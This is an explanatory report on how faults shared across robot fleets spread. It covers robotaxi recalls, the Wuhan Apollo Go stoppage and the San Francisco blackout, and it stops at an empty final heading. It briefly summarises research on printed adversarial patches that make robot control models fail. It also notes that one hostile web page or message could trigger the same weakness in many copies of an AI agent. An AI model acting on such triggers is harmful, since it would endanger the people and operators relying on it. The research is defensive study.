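# Shared faults in fleets of robots: how they spread and how investigators trace them

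## What the machines of a fleet share, and why that changes the risk

A fleet of robots is the set of machines that one operator, or one division of an operator, runs with shared software and support. Robotaxi companies, warehouse operators, sidewalk delivery services and drone display companies all run fleets, some of them large. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put the fleet of Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, at about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and cited a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through US manufacturing* (2025) describes growth as building more vehicles around its "generalizable Waymo Driver", an automated driving system (the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human).

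A defect in a robotaxi's software is in every car that runs the same version. The cars may all drive well for months and then all make the same mistake when the same situation comes up. Human taxi drivers each have their own habits, and one driver's bad habit mostly doesn't spread to the others.

### What the machines have in common

Most of what a fleet shares arrives in a release, which is one dated version of the software, models and maps that the operator sends to the machines. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of robots that run on learned models, gives the example of a fleet that handles laboratory vials. Its release specifies the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it turns camera images into movements), how the software prepares the images, the units and scaling of the movement commands, the controller code and its tuning, the firmware in the motor drives,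 and the hardware versions the release supports.

| Shared element | What the machines have in common | Example of trouble that reaches many of them |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One trained network, copied to every machine | The network misclassifies an unusual kind of vehicle |
| Program code | The programs for planning, control and safety checks | A wrong rule about when to stop |
| Maps and settings | Road maps, speed limits, scaling constants | A closed road that the map still marks as open |
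| Hardware batch | Sensors, motors or batteries from one production run | A connector that lets in water |
| Network | One mobile carrier, one positioning signal | A carrier outage |
| Servers | Dispatch, sign-in, map delivery | An expired security certificate |
| Remote staff | The people who advise the machines, and their procedures | More requests than the staff can answer |
| Surroundings | The same streets, weather and power grid | A power cut that darkens the traffic lights |

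Some shared factors affect only part of a fleet. A hardware batch may cover one car in five, and a storm covers one city. Other things have to be specific to each robot. *Physical AI* has each vial-handling robot keep its own checked calibration for its cameras, tools and force sensors, because no two robots have their cameras mounted in exactly the same place. Two robots with the same model can therefore behave differently, so an investigator can't conclude from the shared model alone that they run the same system.

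Settings are easy to overlook here. Many robot models do not output a movement in centimeters. They output a number on a standard scale, and a settings file converts it. In the common scheme that Tai (2026), in *Same Weights, Different Robot*, analyzed, the conversion is

movement = low + z × (high − low),

where z is the model's output and "low" and "high" are limits taken from the training data. Say the correct limits are −2 cm and +2 cm. An output of 0.75 then moves the arm 1 cm. With limits from a related dataset, −2 cm and +4 cm, the same output moves it 2.5 cm. The model has done nothing different, and a check of its weights would find nothing wrong.

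Tai measured the effect by converting recorded demonstrations of successful robot-arm tasks with the wrong limits and running the resulting movements in a simulator. On one group of tasks, successes fell from 28 out of 28 to 2, and on another from 26 out of 26 to none. Shifting the limits for the first group in steps from right to wrong gave 28, 17, 7, 0 and 2 successes, so even a partial mismatch caused failures. No model was observing the scene and correcting the movements, so a working robot might recover from some of the errors. Still, an operator who sent one wrong settings file to a whole fleet could give every machine the same defect, even if the model was sound.

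### Fault, trigger, failure and exposure

Suppose a company runs sidewalk delivery robots, and its latest release contains a model that mistakes reflections on wet pavement for holes. This is a *fault*, a defect in a design, program, model, setting or part. Every robot has the fault as soon as it is updated, but nobody notices in dry weather. The *trigger* is the situation or input that turns the fault into a failure, here a wet street crossing under lamps at night. The *failure* is the event in which a machine does not do what it should, in this case a robot stopping halfway across the road.

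*Exposure* is the number of occasions on which the failure could have occurred. Suppose the fleet makes 20,000 crossings in a dry week, and the failure can occur only on the 200 that are wet and dark. Ten stops are then one in 2,000 of all crossings, but one in 20 of the crossings where the failure was possible. At that rate, a rainy week with 4,000 wet night crossings would cause about 200 stops from the same robots running the same software. An operator who divided by total crossings would mistake the increase for a new problem.

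These terms simplify the scheme that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They call a fault dormant until some input activates it, and they add a stage between fault and failure, the error. An error is a wrong internal state, such as a false hole in the robot's map of the pavement. Many errors never lead to a failure because the machine does not use that part of its state or overwrites it in time. They also separate faults that an engineer can trigger at will from "elusive" ones, whose triggers depend on rare combinations of conditions. They say that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive.

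The technical literature uses "error" and "fault" differently from this report. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international standard in which an error can be a human mistake and a fault is how that error appears in the software, so the error comes before the fault. The paper also notes that usage varies between standards and fields. "An error" may therefore refer to a programmer's slip in one incident report and a corrupted memory value in another.

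### Independent, common-cause and cascading failures

Failures are *independent* when one machine's failure doesn't change another's chance of failing. For example, a motor burning out in one robot doesn't make a wheel more likely to jam in another across town.

In a *common-cause failure*, several machines fail from one cause. The cause may be a shared fault, which is one fault present in many machines, like the misread reflections. It may also be a shared service, such as a sign-in server that goes down, or an outside event that hits machines with nothing wrong with them. In *Data Survivability in Networks of Mobile Robots in Urban Disaster Environments*, Kourtellis, Iamnitchi and colleagues (2012) modeled robots searching damaged buildings and bridges, and found the usual assumption of independent failures too narrow. Alongside independent breakdowns, they simulated the loss of every robot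 in one work area, as when a building collapses, and the loss of several neighboring areas together, as when a levee breaks. Copying a robot's data to the robot beside it protects the data if one battery dies, but not if a falling wall destroys both robots.

Nuclear engineers have long had to plan for the loss of several safety systems at once. In a common-cause failure, they look for both the cause and a "coupling factor" that lets it reach more than one component. Design, installation, maintenance and environment can all be coupling factors. The table above in effect lists the coupling factors in a robot fleet.

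In a *cascading failure*, one machine's failure causes another's. For example, a delivery robot stops on a curb ramp, and the robots behind it cannot get off the road. Avižienis and colleagues describe the general mechanism, in which a component's failure to deliver correct service acts as an external fault on any component that depends on it.

An investigator can tell a cascade from a common cause by asking what would have happened without the earlier failure. The failure spread if the second robot would otherwise have kept driving, but the two share a cause if it would have stopped anyway. Both patterns can occur in the same event. A shared fault might stop 50 robots, and their requests for remote assistance (advice from a person elsewhere) might then fill the queue, so that a healthy robot with an ordinary question gets no answer and stops too.

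The timing of failures is a poor guide to whether robots share a fault. Robots with a shared fault fail together only if the trigger reaches them together, and the wet-pavement fault would show up in one city in October and in another in March. Similarity between errors isn't conclusive either. Avižienis and colleagues observe that faults with a common cause generally produce similar errors but can produce quite different ones, and that independent faults sometimes produce similar errors.

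### The same average and a different worst day

Take 1,000 robots, each with a 0.001 chance of failing on a given day, independently of the rest. On average one robot fails per day. No robot fails on about 37 percent of days, exactly one on another 37 percent, two on 18 percent, and three or more on the remaining 8 percent. The chance of exactly k failures is

C(1000, k) × 0.001^k × 0.999^(1000 − k),

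where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k robots out of 1,000. Adding the terms from k = 10 upward gives about 0.00000011. Ten or more robots fail on the same day roughly once in ten million days, or once in some 25,000 years.

Now suppose the robots never fail separately, but one shared fault stops all 1,000 of them once in 1,000 days. Each robot still fails once per 1,000 days on average, and the fleet still averages one failure per day, but all 1,000 failures come on the same day. The standard deviation of the daily count, a measure of how much it varies around its average, rises from about 1 to about 32.

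An operator with enough staff to fetch ten stranded robots a day can easily handle the independent fleet. With the shared fault, fetching every robot by hand would take the same staff 100 days. Spare robots do not help, because they run the same release. Avižienis and colleagues explain that identical backups rest on the assumption that hardware components fail independently, and that they give no protection against a reproducible design fault present in every copy.

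How much worse the second fleet is depends on the kind of harm its failures cause. If each failure delays one parcel, a thousand failures on one day do about as much harm as one a day for a thousand days, and the operator has little reason to prefer either arrangement. Blocked roads can do more harm when they happen together. An ambulance can get around one stopped vehicle, but it may have no way through if vehicles have stopped on every route to the hospital. Mass stoppages have happened, for example among robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan.

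Actual fleets fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a little sharing makes days with many failures much more likely. Reliability engineers use the term beta factor for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Suppose the beta factor is 1 percent for the 1,000 robots and the common cause stops all of them. Each robot then has a 0.00099 chance per day of failing alone, and the whole fleet has a 0.00001 chance per day of stopping, which works out to once in about 274 years. This makes a day with ten or more failures roughly a hundred times as likely as under full independence. With a beta factor of 10 percent, the whole fleet stops about once in 27 years.

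The everyday failure log gives almost no warning of this. In a typical year without a mass stoppage, the fleet with the 1 percent beta factor would have about 361 failures and the fully independent fleet 365, a difference much smaller than the 19 or so by which the yearly total varies by chance. So a long record of scattered breakdowns can show that individual robots are reliable without showing that the fleet is safe from a common stop.

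The difference between independent and shared faults grows with fleet size. If machines fail independently at a constant rate, expanding a fleet from 4,000 to 20,000 machines raises failures from about 4 a day to about 20, and the daily count varies less relative to its average. A shared fault in the larger fleet stops five times as many machines.

### What an operator gains from sharing

Operators accept this risk because uniform machines are cheaper to repair and improve. Replacing a worn wheel fixes only one robot, but correcting the wet-pavement model fixes all 1,000 once they receive the new release, including those in dry cities that have never shown the problem.

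The machines can also learn from one another's work. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a system in which up to 96 robots pooled their attempts at a task to train one model, which was then installed on all of them. The starting model had been trained on human demonstrations and corrections. After that, people only marked each attempt as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a robot failed, the training program took up to three seconds of its camera images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt. It searched the pool for similar moments in successful attempts, many of them by other robots, and gave those successful examples extra weight in the next round of training. On a phone-packaging task, tested over 120 trials on two robots that had contributed no training data, the success rate rose from 79.2 percent with the earlier model (25 failures)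 to 98.3 percent (2 failures).

The same experiment also shows that independent failures can be tolerable. During the 96-robot run, a local fault occurred every 22 minutes on average. The training system restarted the affected robot's software while the others kept working, and these faults took up only 1.3 percent of total robot time.

Shared learning spreads errors as well as improvements. If an operator wrongly marked a failed attempt as a success, the movements from that attempt would enter the data that every robot learns from. *Physical AI* warns that retraining after every deviation can teach a model to compensate for a deteriorating machine. In a fleet, an adjustment that suits one robot's worn gripper would also go to robots whose grippers are fine. Operators can limit such effects, for instance by sending a new release to a few machines first, but this makes the fleet somewhat less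 uniform and so harder to manage.

Copies of one AI model that work as software agents, writing code or handling customer requests, also form a fleet. They share weights, standing instructions, tools and servers, and an operator can start thousands of them in minutes. The copies can behave differently, because most such systems choose their output partly at random and each copy sees different material. But a weakness in the model is present in every copy, and a web page or message that triggers it in one is likely to trigger it in many others. If two firms rent the same model from one developer, a fault in the weights is present in both firms' fleets, even though each fleet has its own instructions and tools.

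## Faults in a shared model or software release

A fault enters a release when somebody changes one of its parts, for example by writing a new rule for pulling over or retraining a model on last month's recordings. The company then assembles the release, tests it in simulation and on a few machines, gives it a date and sends it to the fleet. Each machine downloads the files and checks that they match the original. This check detects damaged downloads but not faults in the original, so every machine that installs the release has the fault.

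Testing can miss faults that are rarely triggered. Suppose a trigger occurs once in a million miles on average, and a company drives 100,000 test miles. The chance that the test cars never encounter it is e^(−0.1), or about 90 percent. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day covers the same distance every day, so it would encounter the trigger about once every ten days. Simulation adds many more miles, but it helps only if the simulated streets contain the trigger.

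Operators can sometimes say when a fault entered the software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, on a fault involving school buses, covers software from the August 20, 2025 release until the November 5 release. In other cases nobody publishes a starting date, and the fault may have been in the cars for years.

### Code errors, wrong settings and gaps in training

An ordinary code error is a mistake in instructions that a programmer wrote. *Results of the Survey Failures in Robotics and Intelligent Systems* (Wienke and Wrede, 2017) reports a 2015 survey of 61 robot developers, most of them university researchers. The developers rated hardware faults as the most frequent cause of failures, followed by problems with configuration, coordination between components, deployment and program logic. But of the 21 who described a typical bug, 10 described a basic programming mistake, such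 as a memory leak.

Wienke and Wrede suggest that the mismatch arises because developers notice a crash inside one component at once and fix it as part of the day's work, so they may not think of it as a system failure. If that is right, the crudest errors are the least likely to reach a fleet, and those that do get through appear only in an unusual situation or combination of components. The survey relied on respondents' memories. It also covered research robots, so commercial fleets may have a different mix of faults.

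A wrong setting does its damage while the code and the model stay intact, as with the mismatched movement limits in Tai's experiment. Map entries can do the same. In May 2024 a driverless Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required four conditions at once:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
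- The car's perception system gave the pole a low "damage score", apparently an estimate of how much harm hitting it would do.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car steer away.

Waymo estimated that all 672 of its driverless cars had the fault, though only one had hit a pole. The company changed the software and the map.

A learned model can be faulty even if every line of code and every setting is correct. Training adjusts the model's weights until its outputs match a set of examples, so the examples constrain its behavior mainly in similar situations. In a very different situation, the model still outputs a movement, which may show no more hesitation than any other. Engineers can't find this kind of fault by reading the program.

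Outsiders often can't tell whether a fault comes from a gap in training or a missing rule. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes cars that could slow down without stopping after they detected a dangerously flooded lane on a higher-speed road. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so the newer equipment had the fault too.

### Two robotaxis and one tow truck

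On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup truck backwards along a center turn lane. The pickup's steerable wheels, now at the rear, were turned to one side, so it trailed at an angle and stuck out into the travel lane on the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and struck the pickup with its front left side. The tow truck did not stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car struck the same pickup.

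Both collisions happened at low relative speed. Neither car had riders, and nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) states that 444 cars had the affected software and that all of them had the defect.

The software predicted the pickup's motion incorrectly. A driverless car continually forecasts where nearby vehicles will be over the next few seconds and plans a path through the space it expects to be free. The direction a vehicle faces normally indicates where it will go, and a towed vehicle normally swings into line behind the one pulling it. The pickup stayed out of line with the tow truck and did not travel in the direction it faced. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the error to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks.

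Waymo has not published the path the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would swing back behind the tow truck and leave the lane clear. The recall report lists the cause as "not reported", so it is also unclear whether a programmer's rule was wrong or a learned model was trained on too few examples of improper towing.

The trigger was rare. By February 2024 Waymo's cars had driven more than 10 million miles without a human driver, and the recall covers equipment dating back to March 2022. But the tow truck kept moving through streets where other Waymo cars were driving, all with the same fault. The first collision did not cause the second, so this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade. The second car still had the fault because a car's software does not change when another car has an accident. Neither of Waymo's two accounts gives the number of its cars that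 passed the tow truck safely, so outsiders cannot calculate how often the trigger led to a collision.

Waymo began sending out corrected software on December 20 and finished on January 12, 2024. During those 24 days, some cars still had the fault. Waymo issued the recall, a manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy, after the repair. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, dates Waymo's report February 13. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. It said the notice served to inform the public.

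### Why copies repeat a mistake, and why they sometimes differ

A trained model is a fixed calculation. Two copies that receive the same image, instruction, sensor readings and random numbers will output the same movement, apart from tiny rounding differences between computer chips. Real robots never receive exactly the same image, but similar images usually lead to similar outputs. A mistake therefore tends to recur across a range of similar situations, such as when a badly towed truck is viewed from different angles.

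Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a rare physical test in *VLA-REPLICA*. They trained several control models on 500 human demonstrations, then ran four of them on two copies of a low-cost robot arm, built separately at different locations. Three of the four were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. On five familiar tasks, such as folding a towel, the average success rate was 49 percent on the first arm and 48 percent on the second. On three tasks with new objects or colors, it was 55 and 50 percent.

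The results of the individual trials suggest that a model tended to fail in the same scenes on both arms, which similar averages alone would not show. Each model tried the same 40 scenes once on each arm, which gives 160 pairs of attempts. A model that had failed a scene on the first arm also failed it on the second in 59 of 78 cases (76 percent), compared with 23 of 82 cases (28 percent) when it had succeeded on the first.

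Some of this pattern comes from scenes that are hard for any model, and comparing different models on the first arm shows roughly how much. When one model failed a scene, another failed it 57 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent when the first succeeded. One copy's result is thus a much better guide to another copy's result than to a different model's, though the outcome still changed in 42 of the 160 pairs.

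Calibration is one reason copies differ. The motors in these arms use position numbers from 0 to 4,095, and assembly leaves each motor with its own zero point. The software converts the model's output with the formula

motor position = scale × angle + offset,

where the scale and offset come from a calibration of that particular arm. If the 4,096 positions cover a full turn, an uncorrected offset of 50 positions is an error of 4.4 degrees. A gripper 30 cm from the joint would then miss its target by about 2.3 cm, which is enough to drop a small block.

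Wear and position can also make robots with the same software behave differently. One robot may have a scratched lens, and another may stand where a box hides the handle it has to grasp. Many current models also generate a movement by starting from random numbers and refining them in steps, so even the same robot may move differently when it faces the same scene twice. A mistake that requires both a certain scene and certain random numbers will appear in only some of the robots that encounter that scene.

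### What happens when the camera, the lighting or the objects change

Researchers have measured the effect of changed surroundings most thoroughly in simulation. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) created 10,030 altered versions of a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks and tested ten models on them. Each version changed one aspect, such as the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) ran six publicly released models through the same altered tasks, three times each. The table gives the average success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

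| Condition | Ten models, Fei and colleagues | Six models, Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 91 | 97 |
| Changed lighting | 67 | 95 |
| Changed background | 72 | 88 |
| Extra or moved objects | 59 | 80 |
| Changed starting position of the arm | 27 | 60 |
| Changed camera viewpoint | 26 | 58 |

The newer models coped much better, and lighting hardly affected them, but camera changes still made them fail about two times in five on average. On the standard tasks, all six models were within 1.6 percentage points of one another, but after camera changes their success rates ranged from 40 to 73 percent. An operator would have learned little from a model's standard score about how it would perform with a displaced camera. Wang and colleagues caution that these simulated results do not establish safety or reliability in real workplaces.

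According to *AnyCamVLA* (2026), models are so sensitive to camera position because they work from flat images without information about where the camera is, and so become too closely fitted to the viewpoints in their training data. Dimming the light doesn't change where a cup appears in the image, but moving the camera does, even though the cup itself hasn't moved. A model that has linked positions in the image to arm movements will then reach for the wrong spot.

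The same weakness appears on physical robots. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, trained a model on recordings from three camera positions and tested it on three tasks, including closing a laptop and taking headphones off a stand. The model succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts from the familiar positions and 48 of 90 from three new ones. They added a training rule that pushed the model to output the same movement for simultaneous images from different cameras. With the rule, the model succeeded in 79 of 90 attempts from the familiar positions and 67 of 90 from the new ones.

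In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), models succeeded 90 to 100 percent of the time even under large changes in lighting, but success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its normal position. The models tolerated larger shifts in the external camera's position.

The evidence on changed objects is mixed. Fei and colleagues found that several models did almost as well with extra objects in the scene, but much worse when the object they had to handle was in a new place. They concluded that the models had partly memorized positions. On a physical robot, *DAM-VLA* (2026) found that an existing model's success rate fell only slightly, from 65.7 to 60.0 percent, with new objects, backgrounds and distractors. With 80 trials in total, that difference could be chance.

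More varied training helps, but mostly with the kinds of change it includes. Fei and colleagues retrained one model on over 20,000 varied recordings, and its success rate rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent under camera changes but only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent under changed starting positions. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), training on altered scenes raised a newer model's overall score on the altered tasks from 80.2 to 91.8 percent, but resistance to visual changes again did not fully carry over to new starting positions.

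Better designs can also close part of the gap. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), a widely used model scored 16 percentage points lower with cameras in new positions, while a model designed to handle different camera arrangements scored less than one point lower. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026), trained only on the ordinary demonstrations, scored 87.8 percent on the altered tasks and 98.2 percent on the standard tasks.

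A weakness shared by a whole fleet can look like a defect in one robot. If a forklift knocks one robot's camera out of place, only that robot starts dropping parts, and a technician may reasonably blame the camera. But every robot runs the same model, which is sensitive to camera position. If the company later fits a new camera bracket to the whole fleet, all the robots may start dropping parts in the same week.

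An attacker can also create a trigger. Researchers have made printed patterns that disrupt a control model when they appear in a robot's view. In the physical tests of *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), one pattern made the robot fail all nine runs, three on each of three tasks. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulation one pattern cut average success from 95.5 percent to about 35 percent on the model used to make it, and from 99 percent to about 42 percent on another model. These experiments did not involve fleets, so it is an inference that one pattern could mislead every robot with the same model. The inference is strong because those robots share the same weights and the simulated pattern worked even on a different model.

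### Errors carried by pooled training

A single failed attempt marked as a success usually matters little among thousands of correct labels. A labeling rule that is wrong in the same way every time is more dangerous, because more data only adds more of the same error. For example, a delivery company's labeling program might count a parcel as delivered whenever the gripper opens over a doorstep, even if the parcel then rolls into the street. If a few robots drop parcels this way, the program marks their attempts as successes, and the next release, trained on those labels, spreads the behavior to robots that used to put parcels down properly. Those robots then record more bad drops, which the program also marks as successes.

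Training in the 96-robot experiment also gave some successful moments extra weight, so a false success could have had a disproportionate effect.

The full path from a wrong label on one robot's attempt to a failure in another robot has so far been inferred from how pooled training works, though experiments on single models support parts of it. In their work on camera positions, Huang and colleagues deliberately mismatched the image pairs in their added training rule, so that the rule pushed the model toward the same movement in unrelated situations. In simulation, mismatching the pairs lowered success from 94.2 to 50.8 percent with the normal camera and from 87.2 to 25.8 percent with moved cameras. Each image still had its correct movement label, so the mismatched pairs alone caused the drop. However, they mismatched the pairs throughout training, so the result is weak evidence about the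 effect of occasional mismatches.

More direct evidence shows that shared demonstrations can teach a bad habit. Fei and colleagues found that one model did about as well on one group of tasks when its instructions were left blank. When they changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Wang and colleagues point out that standard task sets reward such shortcuts because they repeat the same layouts and use few forms of instruction. In a warehouse where each shelf always held the same product, robots trained on recordings made there could learn to go by the shelf and ignore the order. Nobody would notice until the staff rearranged the stock, when every robot with that model could bring the wrong product.

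## Failures of shared networks, servers and human support

Machines with sound software can still fail together if something they all depend on stops working. In the 96-robot experiment, the robots sent their camera images to distant servers, which calculated every movement. A robotaxi drives itself, but it needs a mobile network and the company's servers for dispatch, new maps and contact with staff. It also sometimes needs advice from a person. The harm from an outage depends largely on what each machine does while the service is unavailable.

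Engineers generally program driverless cars to stop and ask for remote assistance when the software can't decide what to do, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, told Fortune. This is usually sensible for a single car, because other drivers can go around it and help arrives soon. But it depends on the rest of the traffic moving and staff being free. If 100 cars stop at once, the recovery crews fall behind, as in the earlier example of a thousand stranded robots, and the stopped cars can block the crews' way.

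Where a car stops also matters. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard definitions need a "floor", a minimum that a stop must meet before it counts as a safe outcome. The industry classes robotaxis as level 4, meaning they handle their own failures without a human taking over. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs one level lower.

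### The Wuhan stoppage of March 31, 2026

Apollo Go is the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, and Wuhan is its largest market. From about 8:57 pm on a Tuesday, the city's traffic police received calls about Apollo Go cars stopped in the middle of roads. Videos showed the cars with hazard lights flashing on main roads and elevated highways while other drivers steered around them, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. Police, transport officials and Apollo Go staff went to the cars. Early the next morning, the police said that all passengers were out safely and nobody was hurt. They said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system failure", but they were still looking for the exact cause.

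Almost everything else known about the evening comes from passengers and the press. A passenger named Lu was on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road when his car stopped. The app still showed the trip as active, and after about half an hour a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue", as Wang reports in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026). *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*, from the Hong Kong news site HK01, adds that trucks were speeding past on both sides and that his calls from the rear screen kept cutting off. Some time after 10 pm the car drove itself to the shoulder. Lu could open the doors but was afraid to get out, so he stayed until police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 pm. If the car could still drive to the shoulder, its driving software had probably not failed.

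Reports disagree about whether the emergency button worked. HK01 quotes Lu as saying it was no use at all, while Wang writes that the car left the carriageway only after the emergency system responded. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that another passenger pressed the button and reached an agent within seconds. The agent blamed a network fault and offered a refund, and the passenger opened the door and walked away. The button could have worked for some passengers and not others because the connection was patchy or because there were too many calls for too few agents.

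The police did not say how many cars stopped. The figure of "at least 100" comes from a traffic officer in a video, according to The Standard, citing Reuters. In July the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) put the number at 80 to 100, and Carscoops, citing Nikkei Asia, put it at around 200. Estimates of the Wuhan fleet's size also vary. stheadline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) gives about 400 cars, while an automatically generated summary published with Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) gives more than 1,000. The share that stopped could therefore be anywhere from under a tenth to a half.

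That range makes the cause hard to work out. If a server that every car needed had gone down, nearly all the cars on the road should have stopped. An outage in part of the mobile network, or a command sent to selected cars, would have stopped only some.

Accounts of collisions also come from the press. Wang mentions videos of cars being hit from behind, and 凤凰网科技 and Carscoops both report several collisions. The police statement says only that nobody was injured.

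### Two explanations and no official finding

The first explanation to circulate was a lost connection. 凤凰网科技 states as fact that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and that this triggered a fallback stop in each car, but it names no source. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang's outlet that a communication failure was more likely than a driving software failure. He was commenting as an outsider, within a day or so of the event.

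A different account appeared in late April. According to NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, investigators had preliminarily concluded that Baidu engineers, without permission, ordered moving cars to stop where they were to collect data. Carscoops attributes the story to one unnamed source.

The two accounts call for different repairs. If the connection failed, each car stopped on its own, and Baidu needs cars that behave better when they are cut off, as a draft Chinese standard would require. If engineers sent a stop command, the connection must have worked well enough to carry it and the cars responded correctly. The weakness is then in the rules on who may send commands to cars in traffic, and to how many at a time. The "network" message that passengers heard fits the first account better, though a service desk overwhelmed with calls may give everyone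 the same stock answer.

On April 2 an official at Wuhan's transport bureau said that official notices would give the findings and the corrective measures. NOWnews expected a final report by the end of May. As of September 5, according to FintecDaily, Apollo Go had still disclosed neither the cause nor the details of any repair. A November 27 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026), also gives no cause and refers only to an abnormal stoppage of many cars.

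### The permit freeze and the restart

Apollo Go stopped offering paid rides anywhere in Wuhan on April 1. That month national ministries met officials from cities with robotaxi programs and ordered them to carry out safety checks. NOWnews reports that the authorities also called in eight companies, including Baidu's competitors Pony.ai and WeRide. On April 29 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new permits for level 4 vehicles. 林's *百度蘿蔔快跑集體癱瘓 中國暫停發放自駕車新牌照* reports that this prevented all companies from adding cars to their fleets, starting new trials or entering new cities. The freeze therefore also affected Pony.ai and WeRide, which said their existing services were running normally. AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China resumes issuing robo-taxi permits after safety review*, citing The Straits Times, reports that the government later began issuing permits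 again in some cities.

Apollo Go returned to service slowly in Wuhan. On August 3, 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could order rides again in three districts, mostly on the outskirts, away from the busiest roads. FintecDaily describes users completing trips in one of them, the economic development zone, while users in another, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. But according to 虎嗅网, city authorities told residents in November that Apollo Go was road-testing in the development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial trials. This seems inconsistent with the service having been open there since August. The August reports rest largely on posts by users, and the two accounts may describe different stages of one gradual restart.

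On August 18 Apollo Go also updated the risk notice in its app. FintecDaily reports that the notice now lists network faults, lost communications, hacking and power failures as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a ride.

### The San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025

The San Francisco case is much better documented, because a judge at California's utilities commission sent Waymo written questions. A fire at a PG&E substation had cut off power to nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo (2026) explains in its answers that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may cross, and waits for the answer before moving. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars on the road.

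The first traffic signals failed around noon, and for hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some of them back, but only because its own depots had lost power. At about 5 pm the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

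Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, according to the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars could mostly handle a dark signal, but the staff could not keep up with their requests. Koopman, in Fortune, called it an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars, and thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. By Waymo's timeline, that would have stopped service at most 55 minutes earlier, though the trouble was at its worst during that time.

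Waymo counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of nearly two per car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and San Francisco's county transportation authority, SFCTA, both mistakenly described these stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. More than 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. People had to fetch the remaining cars, 62 of them according to a Waymo spokesperson and at least 63 according to SFCTA.

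The number of stops is a rough measure of the harm. It includes stops that had nothing to do with dark signals, such as cars held up in a crowded merge. A 110-second stop in the middle of an intersection does not count, and a 40-minute stop counts the same as a two-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic.

Emergency services also had to wait on the phone to reach Waymo. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA says that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire that caused the blackout. A state law that took effect in July 2026 requires operators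 to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

Smith, writing within days of the blackout, also suggested that the mobile network might have failed or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Waymo mentioned neither in its account and described only a backlog of requests. Smith also suggested that the company prioritized requests badly, which Waymo's account doesn't rule out. Pictures from that evening show some robotaxis blocking others, so answering one car's request might not have helped until another car had moved. Staff who took requests strictly in order of arrival could then have spent their time on cars that had no room to drive.

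### How a backlog builds up

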